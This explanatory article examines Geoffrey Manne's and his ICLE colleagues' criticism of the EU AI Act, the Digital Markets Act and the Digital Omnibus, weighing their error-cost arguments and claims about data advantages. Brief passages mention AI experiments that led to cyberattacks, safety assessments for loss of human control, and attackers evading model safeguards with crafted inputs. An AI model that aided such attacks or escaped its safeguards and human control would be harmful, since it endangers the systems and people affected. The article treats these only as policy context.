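# Geoffrey Manne's critique of the EU AI Act and European digital regulation

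## Who is Geoffrey Manne, and which European laws does he criticise?

Geoffrey Manne is an American legal scholar and the founder and president of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Portland, Oregon, that opposes much of the European Union's recent digital legislation. The two EU laws most relevant to the argument over artificial intelligence are the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which sets duties for AI systems and models according to the risk lawmakers think they pose, and the Digital Markets Act, or DMA (Regulation 2022/1925), which imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. Manne has written a good deal about the DMA but has mostly left the AI Act to his colleagues.

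Manne founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) in 2009, according to its biography of him, *Geoffrey A. Manne*. Before that he taught at Lewis & Clark Law School, practised antitrust (competition) law, and worked in Microsoft's legal department and, briefly, at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority. He was also a research assistant to Richard Posner, a judge and one of the best-known figures in law and economics. That school judges a legal rule by how it affects people's incentives and whether its benefits exceed its costs. Manne's colleagues Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) explained the test to the White House science office in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*: a regulation should correct a demonstrated market failure, use a tool that fits the failure, and go ahead only if it does more good than harm.

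In a footnote to those comments, ICLE discloses that it takes money from foundations, individuals and companies, including firms whose interests align or conflict with its conclusions. It says there that most of this money comes without conditions, but it names no donors. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, found three gifts in tax filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, and in 2022 $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. The last gift is a reason to check ICLE's figures on what regulation costs technology companies, but it doesn't determine whether an argument about a legal definition is sound.

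### Who signed what

Manne's signed work on AI is about competition. In February 2024, he and Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, disputed the idea that large stores of user data give established firms a lasting lead, in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024). The next month, responding to a European Commission consultation on generative AI, they warned the Commission against intervening too soon, in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne and Auer, 2024). With three more colleagues, they wrote to the US Justice Department that July (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024) and to Japan's competition authority in November (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024). In September 2025, Manne, Auer, Lazar Radić, Selçukhan Ünekbaş and Mario Zúñiga signed ICLE's response to the Commission's first review of the DMA. They argued against bringing AI under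 that law as a category of its own.

Manne's colleagues at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wrote the pieces on the AI Act. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a senior scholar at the centre, criticised the bill's definition of AI in *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz, 2021), and criticised its bans as well in a brief the centre published the next year (ICLE, 2022). When the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, the centre issued its statement in his name (ICLE, 2024). About a week later, *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act* (Stout, 2024) addressed the rules for large models. Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, and Barczentewicz also wrote the centre's October 2025 comments on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital laws. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Aralu, Auer and colleagues,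 2026) reviewed the EU's digital rules as a whole, and Manne is not among its six authors. Auer also told a committee of the US Congress in December 2025 that Europe was aiming its rules at successful American firms (ICLE, 2025).

Manne has said little directly about the AI Act. The nearest thing is a footnote in a submission that he and five others signed in June 2023, addressed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. In *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023) objected that the agency's description of AI could cover virtually all software. The footnote added that many policymakers around the world seemed to have the same approach, and cited an article by Barczentewicz on the EU bill. This is weak support for attributing any argument about the AI Act to Manne himself, because he only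 put his name to a colleague's complaint about the breadth of a draft, a year before the final text became law.

### The error-cost framework

Manne's competition work and his colleagues' writing on the AI Act share a way of reasoning about mistakes. A rule can go wrong by blocking beneficial conduct or by allowing harmful conduct. Under the error-cost framework, which comes from antitrust scholarship, the best rule is the one with the lowest total expected cost from both kinds of mistake.

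Manne and Auer wrote in their comments to the Commission that too much enforcement "could cause the very harms that policymakers seek to avert". They gave the example of a competition authority that threatens large technology companies whenever they build generative AI into their products. The authority means to protect competition, but it may be holding back the companies best placed to challenge OpenAI.

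Manne and his co-authors also think that overestimating a technology's harms is the more common mistake. In *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, Manne and Auer (2021) compared critics of big technology companies to dystopian novelists, who exaggerate the dangers of a technology and underrate the improvements it brings. Stout and colleagues, in the 2023 submission that Manne co-signed, cited the Betamax case of 1984 as a legal precedent. The US Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who copied television programmes on its video recorders, because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. Stout and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should weigh the likelihood of harmful uses against the likelihood of harmless or beneficial ones.

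The case for a ban also depends on the size of the possible harm and benefit, though, not just on likelihood. If a new product has a chance *p* of causing harm *H*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*, banning it prevents an average harm of *pH* and forgoes an average benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. The ban is worth having only if *pH* is larger. To use invented figures, if the chance of harm is 10%, the harm is 100 and the benefit is 20, the ban prevents an average harm of 10 (10% of 100) but forgoes an average benefit of 18 (90% of 20), so it is better to allow the product.

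If the harm rises to 300 and everything else stays the same, the ban saves 30 and still loses 18, so it becomes the right choice. The tipping point is a harm of 180. The ban will still be a mistake nine times out of ten, because the product is as likely to be harmless as before. Critics can therefore use Manne's own arithmetic to reply that a small chance of harm can justify acting early if the harm is severe enough.

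Manne's answer is that bad rules last. Fruits and colleagues at ICLE quote a 2024 paper by him and Gus Hurwitz, which argues that if Amazon Prime had been a bad idea, customers would have ignored it and it would have disappeared, whereas a bad regulation has the force of law and no market to eliminate it. Waiting therefore has "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fruits and colleagues cite a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher for this idea. But Arrow and Fisher were writing about environmental preservation. Their irreversible step was developing a natural area, and uncertainty was a reason to hold the developer back. Fruits and colleagues reverse the argument by treating regulation as the irreversible step.

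Whether lawmakers should wait or ban first depends on whether the rule or the harm is harder to reverse. The invented figures illustrate this if the harm stays at 300, harm and benefit both build up evenly over ten years, and one year of experience reveals whether the product is dangerous. Waiting for that year then causes an average harm of 3, far less than the benefit of 18 lost to a permanent ban. If the whole harm happens at once, waiting causes an average harm of 30, and the permanent ban is better. If lawmakers can repeal a mistaken ban after a year, the lost benefit is only 1.8. That last figure assumes people can learn whether the product is dangerous while it is banned. Fruits and colleagues doubt this because, in their view, regulators who act too early lose what market experiments would have taught them.

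Fruits and colleagues' model for delaying regulation well is a 2004 American law on commercial spaceflight. It put off detailed safety rules for the craft until 2023 unless a serious accident happened first, and it required operators to tell passengers the risks and get their consent. As Fruits and colleagues note, the aviation regulator kept licensing launches and enforcing safety standards for the general public throughout. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the rules Congress postponed were mainly for people who had agreed to the risk, while a job applicant rejected by a hiring program has not agreed to any.

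Supporters of early action often appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its effects become clear only once it is hard to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper defending the AI Act, presents the Act as a solution, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to allow innovation. More recent events strengthen the case for early rules. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe badly designed experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved had not yet been publicly released, so a regulator waiting to learn from products in use, as Fruits and colleagues recommend, would not have been monitoring them.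 These incidents are better evidence that harm can come early than that it will be irreversible, and the case for acting first needs some evidence of both.

### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) trace its structure to European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must make sure a product meets set requirements before selling it. The Act also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, regulates others heavily, and leaves most AI with light duties or none.

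The bans cover practices such as some forms of social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character, with unjustified consequences for them) and harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques. They have applied since February 2025. The next tier is high-risk systems, which include AI in products that already need safety checks and AI for listed purposes in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and education. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, and design for human oversight. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm argues that the high-risk category would include even a weekly quiz built by a maths teacher to set each pupil homework at the right level, because it evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer pupils' learning. Grimm made a version of this quiz in 20 minutes. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to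 apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them.

Transparency duties apply to a further group of systems. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, describes the main cases. Chatbots are included because of concerns about impersonation or deceit. Synthetic images, sound, video and text must be marked as artificial. Users of systems that read emotions or sort people by their bodily features must inform the people exposed to them.

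General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, fit badly into a scheme that sorts AI by use. The Commission's first draft had no rules for them. Lawmakers added separate rules after ChatGPT appeared, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, describes the result as a parallel regime. Developers must document how they trained the model, give product-makers the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) interprets these rules as a shift from reacting to AI towards governing it in advance.

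Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

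Stout compares this tier to the Hand formula in American negligence law, under which a person is at fault for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times its severity (*B* < *PL*). The formula is close to the error-cost sum. He objects that a court applies it to one party's conduct in one case, while the Act presumes risk wherever a large model is operating. He is right about the difference, but the argument from severe harm is strongest for this tier, and it applies far better to a frontier model than to the maths teacher's quiz. City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the Act does surprisingly little about catastrophic risk.

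### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA lists types of "core platform service", such as search engines, app stores and operating systems, and the Commission designates the largest providers as gatekeepers. A company normally qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company can contest the designation, and the Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPadOS. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, listed seven gatekeepers in October 2024: Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, ByteDance and Booking.com. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data across its services without consent or rank its own products above those of rivals, and it must give other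 firms access to features of its devices on equal terms. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences, and can break it up as a last resort.

A two-person firm that sells exam-marking software may therefore face the heaviest ordinary duties in the AI Act and none under the DMA. Amazon has DMA duties as a marketplace whether or not any AI is involved. The AI Act considers scale only at its systemic-risk tier, where it measures the computing power used to train a model, while the DMA measures turnover and users. Both laws restrict conduct in advance (*ex ante*). Manne and his co-signatories to ICLE's DMA response would rather leave AI to ordinary EU competition law, under which an authority examines what a particular firm has already done in a particular market and acts if it was unlawful (*ex post*).

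## What do Manne's colleagues at ICLE object to in the AI Act?

Manne's colleagues object mainly that the AI Act covers too much software, regulates a technology when it should address particular harms, imposes rules on general-purpose models that nobody had properly assessed, and ignores the privacy and copyright laws that were already holding European developers back. Mikołaj Barczentewicz wrote or co-wrote most of this criticism.

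### Whether the Act covers ordinary software

The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI as software that used any technique on an attached list and generated outputs for goals set by humans. The list went beyond machine learning to include logic-based and statistical methods. In December 2021, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Barczentewicz and Benjamin Mueller asked what software isn't ultimately logic-based. They gave the example of a school using a spreadsheet macro to check whether an applicant's postcode is in the catchment area. Under the draft, the macro would have been high-risk AI because it helped decide who got a place. Barczentewicz repeated the warning in March 2022 in ICLE's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which described the draft's scope as "virtually all software" but acknowledged that EU governments were trying to fix it.

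Lawmakers then dropped the list. The final definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, part of an online copy of the law, has these elements:

- The system is "machine-based", which excludes nothing that runs on a computer.
- It operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Barczentewicz and Stout (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, objected that this could include very low levels.
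- It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that a system can qualify even if it never changes in use.
- It has explicit or implicit objectives, as practically all software does.
- It "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, for example a forecast, a piece of text or a decision.
- Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, which again excludes very little.

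Nearly everything therefore depends on the word "infers". Recital 12, a passage in the Act's preamble that guides interpretation, excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). But under the same recital, inference includes both machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based methods, which reason from knowledge people have encoded. Barczentewicz and Stout worried about three old techniques close to this boundary, any of which an employer could use to sort job applicants.

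Suppose first that experienced recruiters write several hundred rules about qualifications and careers, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach a conclusion about each applicant. This is an expert system, a technique in use since 1965. The fact that people wrote every rule suggests that the Act doesn't apply, but it may apply because the engine reasons from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025) support applying it. One of their examples of AI is an early medical expert system that uses doctors' encoded knowledge to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

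A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether the applicant has a licence and then whether she has five years' experience. If the personnel department drew the chart, a program that applies it only follows human instructions, and the Act doesn't cover it. If a program chose the questions by analysing 10,000 past hiring decisions, it learned its rules from data, and the Act almost certainly covers it, even if the two charts are identical and reject the same people.

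A random forest trains hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Nobody writes its rules, so it is an AI system on any sensible reading.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines also exclude simple data processing under human instructions, classical heuristics (predefined rules of thumb) and basic statistical prediction. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, another firm's summary, describes a further exclusion for some systems that use established methods such as linear or logistic regression. The Commission accepts that these systems can infer but excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes inference the test, and it matters commercially because lenders have long used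 logistic regression to score borrowers. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, criticised the guidelines the day after publication in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

Still, the guidelines address much of ICLE's concern. The school's macro is now outside the law, and so is the recruitment website in Barczentewicz and Mueller's second example, which only warned applicants who lacked a required licence. The criticism that the Act covers "virtually all software" was fair for the 2021 draft but is wrong about the final version. The Act's treatment of older techniques is still uncertain, and the guidelines can't settle it because they are not binding and will change with experience, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* acknowledges. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025.

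Barczentewicz and Stout also argued that programmers now use AI tools to write code, so people no longer "solely" define the rules in ordinary programs. This argument is weaker because, even without the exclusion, the finished program counts as AI only if it infers something from its input.

### Whether the law should address harms instead

Barczentewicz and Stout's larger objection is that the EU is, in a sense, trying "to regulate the use of math". They would rather rely on laws aimed at specific harms and doubt that EU legislators have shown those laws to be insufficient. Barczentewicz and Mueller had earlier made the same argument about hiring, saying that if the problem is unfair decisions, lawmakers should increase oversight of hiring whether or not an employer uses AI.

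The example of the two identical decision trees supports Manne's colleagues. An applicant rejected using the hand-drawn tree suffers the same harm as one rejected using the machine-made tree, but the Act protects only the second. However, the Act's heavy duties also depend on what a system is for, even though Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing, calls the Act "horizontal", meaning that it applies across sectors. Those duties don't apply, for example, to a random forest that forecasts ice-cream sales.

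Existing law already lets a rejected job applicant sue for discrimination, but she needs evidence of how the employer reached its decision, and the Act's record-keeping and testing duties would help to produce it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this July, lists the risks that lawmakers think are specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The list is reasonable, but it doesn't show that existing law had failed to deal with those risks. Barczentewicz and Stout say they are sceptical, but they don't show that existing law was adequate either, because they don't go through the laws in question.

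Other critics accept the risk-based approach but fault the Act for not following it. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that important parts of the Act don't regulate AI by risk. He objects, for instance, that the Act fixes its risk categories in advance and doesn't weigh a system's risks against its benefits. The second objection is close to ICLE's error-cost reasoning. But Ebers thinks the EU can fix the problem in how it applies the Act, while Barczentewicz and Stout would have preferred a different kind of law.

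Smuha and Yeung (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, think the Act may do far less for fundamental rights than it promises, because it hands crucial regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. In most high-risk areas, a company checks its own system against the rules. ICLE's scholars count those checks as a cost, while Smuha and Yeung doubt that they protect anyone. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can spend a great deal on paperwork that does little for the people its system affects.

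### The bans on social scoring and subliminal techniques

In the 2022 brief, Barczentewicz also criticised two of the draft's bans. According to ICLE's summary, he thought the ban on social scoring could make lenders' and insurers' existing risk scoring illegal. The final text makes this unlikely. It bans a score only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Act also lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses and sets detailed duties for them, so lawmakers probably did not intend to ban them. Lenders should still be able to score people on their repayment history, but scoring them on their social media posts is more likely to break the ban.

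Barczentewicz was harsher about the ban on "subliminal techniques", suggesting that "the drafters may be conflating science and science fiction". He and Mueller had already pointed out that all advertising tries to change behaviour. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, agreed that fears of technological mind control were unfounded and that other laws already gave protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted a broader ban. Its *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* recommended deleting the word "subliminal" and adding economic damage to the harms covered.

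Lawmakers kept the word "subliminal", extended the ban to deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and required "significant harm", which may accumulate over time. The harm requirement should protect ordinary advertising, but it hasn't made the ban clear. Sousa e Silva (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls the whole set of banned practices "ill-defined". Even *Regulating the Unseen*, a law article that treats subliminal AI as a serious threat to democracy, finds "significant harm" ambiguous. It also counts deepfakes and bot campaigns as subliminal methods, though people can see both. Barczentewicz was right to worry about how broadly a court might read the word, given that a sympathetic scholar can stretch it that far.

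### The late rules for general-purpose models

In *EU Digital Fitness Consultation*, Aralu, Auer and colleagues (2026) object that lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose AI late, in response to ChatGPT, and that the Commission's impact assessment (its study of the proposal's costs and benefits) didn't cover them. They cite ICLE's October 2025 comments on the Digital Omnibus as support. In section II.C of those comments, Barczentewicz and Stout blame "last-minute changes" after ChatGPT's success but don't mention an impact assessment.

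The complaint is right about the assessment, which dates from 2021, before those rules existed. It is less accurate about ChatGPT. EU governments had agreed provisions on general-purpose AI systems in a compromise text that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) dates to 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers did add the separate rules for models, including the computing threshold, in the negotiations that followed.

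Aralu and colleagues want any substantial late amendment to trigger a further assessment. Under a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council already carry out such assessments when they consider it appropriate and necessary, so the proposal would mainly remove their discretion. The idea is sensible, and supporters of the model rules could accept it. But an unassessed rule isn't necessarily a bad one, and Aralu and colleagues offer little evidence that the model rules are bad. They say the Commission proposed to ease the Act's burdens "less than a year" after its adoption, but the gap was about 17 months, and the main relief went to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models.

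Providers of all general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models, and the extra duties for systemic risk normally begin at 10²⁵ training operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but doubling the number of parameters would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model above it.

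The threshold measures how much computing went into a model rather than how dangerous it is, and better training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. The Act partly allows for this. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

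Independent experts drafted a code of practice to explain how developers can comply, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and developers who sign it agree to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Barczentewicz and Stout object that the drafting process didn't take AI's potential benefit to the European economy seriously enough, but they don't name any commitment they would remove.

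According to the Act's recitals, the drafters chose to regulate models directly mainly because many other companies build on them. A small company that makes a hiring tool from someone else's model can't see how the developer trained it, so it can't meet its own duties without the developer's help. Gstrein and colleagues add that criminals can use these models to write phishing messages or ransomware, and that attackers can get round a model's safeguards with carefully worded inputs. A developer can address such a weakness once, in the model, whereas thousands of product-makers would each have to work around it. This is a good argument for the documentation duties in particular, which are also fairly cheap to meet compared with safety testing for frontier models.

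### Privacy and copyright law

When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Barczentewicz was surprisingly mild. He said in ICLE's statement that it was difficult to tell whether the Act would have much effect overall, good or bad, because so much depended on rules that had not been written. He even saw "some hope" that the result would be friendlier to innovation than the text suggested. A month earlier, he and Stout had warned that uncertainty about the definition threatened "to cast a shadow over the entire software industry". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a serious risk can have an uncertain outcome, but the March one better reflects what anyone could know at the time.

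His firmer complaint in March was about what the Act left out. He said developers risked "myopic enforcers" applying privacy and copyright law to them disproportionately, and that legislators had given up the chance to deal with this. That fits poorly with the February post, where he and Stout gave copyright law as their example of a well-tested regime for specific harms. If authorities can misapply the older laws so badly, relying on them instead of the AI Act doesn't obviously help developers.

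Barczentewicz and Stout gave more detail in October 2025, mostly blaming the enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than its text. They argue that national privacy authorities act as both prosecutor and judge and put privacy above every other goal. Their best example is an opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together. The opinion lists many measures developers could take but doesn't guarantee that any will be enough. Barczentewicz and Stout contrast it with more practical guidance from the French authority, which suggests that the law itself leaves room for a lighter approach.

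Manne's colleagues at ICLE propose writing proportionality into the GDPR's main text and creating a tribunal with economists and business experts as well as lawyers to decide on enforcement. The tribunal would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. Liberties, a European civil-liberties network, gave the opposite advice in the same consultation. Its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) called on the Commission to reject any pause in the AI Act and to strengthen the assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights.

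### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two laws, one on AI and one mainly on data. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The new dates in the timetable below come from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of AI and the original bans |
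| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education (originally August 2026) |
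| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance harder than they had expected. This partly vindicates ICLE's warnings about cost, but lawmakers were admitting to poor preparation and insisted that they were not lowering the level of protection.

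The Omnibus leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged. It adds an annex, for the bodies that certify high-risk AI, with a category for systems based on "expert and knowledge-based systems". An employer with a hand-written expert system therefore has less reason to think that the Act doesn't cover that system. The employer may get more practical help from the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, because a system outside the high-risk tier carries few duties even if it counts as AI. The Omnibus also softened the one duty that applied to every provider and professional user of AI, who must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

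Lawmakers moved a little towards ICLE's position on whether to regulate AI or regulate harms. They transferred AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law, which must adopt equivalent safety requirements, and they allowed the Commission to limit duties that duplicate other product rules. The new ban on sexual images also addresses a specific, well-documented harm, but it covers only images made with AI.

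The duties for general-purpose models remain, and no one has carried out the missing impact assessment. But lawmakers removed the Commission's power to give the code of practice general legal force, so it stays voluntary.

The second proposal bears on ICLE's complaint about privacy law. The consultation that Barczentewicz and Stout answered had not mentioned the GDPR, but the Commission's proposal a month later included it. *Digital Omnibus*, by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, explains that the proposal would confirm that training AI can be a "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent. The proposal would not create the tribunal that Barczentewicz and Stout want. It was still in the legislative process in July 2026, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that disagreement over its content had delayed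 a vote planned for 29 June.

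## Why does Manne oppose applying the Digital Markets Act to AI?

Manne thinks the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would impose fixed duties on AI companies before anyone knows which of them, if any, will dominate. He also thinks regulators overrate user data and therefore worry about the wrong companies. He and Dirk Auer made the argument about data in early 2024, and in September 2025 they and three colleagues built on it in ICLE's response to the Commission's review of the DMA.

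### What data is supposed to do

A data network effect is a supposed cycle in which a company with many users collects a lot of data and uses it to improve its product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. A newcomer with a better idea but few users may never catch up. Manne and Auer take an example from the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright. When people correct the suggestions of Grammarly, a writing assistant, the company can use the corrections to improve its suggestions for everyone.

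Some economists add that data from one market can help a company take over another. For example, a search engine's owner can see what people are starting to look for before it invests in a new product. The European Commission acted on this idea when it let Google buy the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit only if Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. By the same reasoning, Google, Meta and Amazon should have won in generative AI, since they had enormous stores of data and a decade's experience with the technology.

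Manne and Auer argue that if owning data reliably gave a company a large advantage, newcomers to AI would not have got so far. The breakthrough came from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had an estimated 60% of the market when they wrote. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion led in image generation, although Google and Meta had vast collections of pictures.

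They argue that extra data helps less and less, so having enough matters more than having the most, and that much of the useful data is public or specific to the problem at hand. They also argue that good engineering counts for more than a head start in data. Google overtook Yahoo with far fewer users, and Uber had no customer data when it took on the taxi companies.

Manne and Auer also object in principle to calling data a barrier to entry. They argue that this is close to calling competition itself a barrier, because companies use data to make their products better or cheaper. That is a good reason not to punish a company for having data, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a rival could still enter the market.

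Diminishing returns to data don't settle that either. In an invented example, an assistant scores 70 for quality with a million conversations to learn from, 75 with ten million and 80 with a hundred million. Each extra conversation adds less than the one before, but the company with the most data is still 10 points ahead of the one with the least. A newcomer with "enough" data can compete only if users stop noticing the difference in quality at some point. Manne and Auer rely mostly on reviews of research into earlier digital markets, which can't establish where that point is for chatbots.

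### The market in late 2026

The traffic figures were weak evidence even in 2024 because they dated from the weeks after Google opened Bard to the public. According to the headline of the article Manne and Auer cite for them, Bard's traffic rose 187% the next month.

OpenAI and Anthropic still make some of the strongest models, so Manne and Auer were right that the old platforms would not simply take over. But Google has caught up with them. Manne and Auer had allowed for this possibility, so they warned regulators not to hold the established platforms back. Google's recovery is consistent with both their policy advice and the theory they reject, because few companies have as much user data. Google also has its own chips, cloud business and phone operating system, so its recovery alone doesn't show how much the data contributed.

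The newcomers' success suggests that a company could build a good chatbot without Google's search records, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's own users now give OpenAI a lead over the next newcomer. Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning from many users and learning more about one user. An assistant that remembers two years of someone's work is probably harder to leave than one that remembers nothing. ICLE answered in 2025 that people easily switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini or use several at once.

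The newcomers also depended on the large companies. In a footnote, Manne and Auer quote a January 2024 article by Ganesh Sitaraman and Tejas Narechania, which reported that Amazon had recently invested $4 billion in Anthropic and that Microsoft held 49% of OpenAI. In their March 2024 comments to the Commission, Manne and Auer warned against threatening established companies that form partnerships with AI startups. They have a point, since those partnerships helped fund the competition they praise, but a startup that needs Microsoft's money and computers is poor evidence that Microsoft's size doesn't matter.

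In ICLE's 2025 response, Manne and his co-signatories concede some of this. They see "more credible risks of bottlenecks" in chips, where Nvidia has a commanding lead, and in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate AI work. But they argue that cloud customers often change supplier and that Oracle has won large AI contracts. Their argument about data has held up fairly well, but it doesn't cover computing power, capital or distribution.

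### AI as a core platform service

In the September 2025 response, Manne and his co-signatories argue against adding AI to the DMA's list of core platform services. They say AI isn't one service. Software that reads X-rays, for example, doesn't compete with a model that predicts the shape of proteins, so it makes little sense to measure market power in "AI". They also oppose a narrower category for services like ChatGPT, because nobody yet knows what the main kinds of AI service will be, and fixed duties could discourage developers from trying different designs. They add that startups rather than the established platforms took the early lead.

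They would let competition authorities judge each case by asking who the customers are, what the product is and what could replace it. They would accept a new category in the DMA only after evidence that a market had tipped towards a few entrenched providers, followed by a study of costs and benefits. That condition is demanding because it rules out acting before a market tips, which is what the DMA's supporters want to do.

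The first argument is correct, but few people dispute it. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) makes the same point, that "AI" can mean a model, a chatbot or a feature of a search engine. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted a category for generative AI, and the argument about immaturity is a better reply to them.

Manne and his co-signatories also recommend relying on the AI Act for systemic risks. This is one of the few times Manne has endorsed a view of that law, and it is more favorable than his colleagues' usual view. But the AI Act doesn't help much with competition. For example, it wouldn't stop Google from giving its own assistant better access to Android phones than it gives a rival's assistant.

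Companies the DMA might affect make a similar case. Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, presents a study that also favors ordinary competition law. Peters was writing for the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the trade body that has funded ICLE. According to Commission staff, the smaller group that urged caution in the consultation included gatekeepers and their affiliates. The agreement is therefore less independent than it looks, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

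### What designation would mean for ChatGPT

The Commission may not need a new category, because the DMA's list already includes virtual assistants. It had designated none by April 2026, when it said it would assess whether some AI services qualify.

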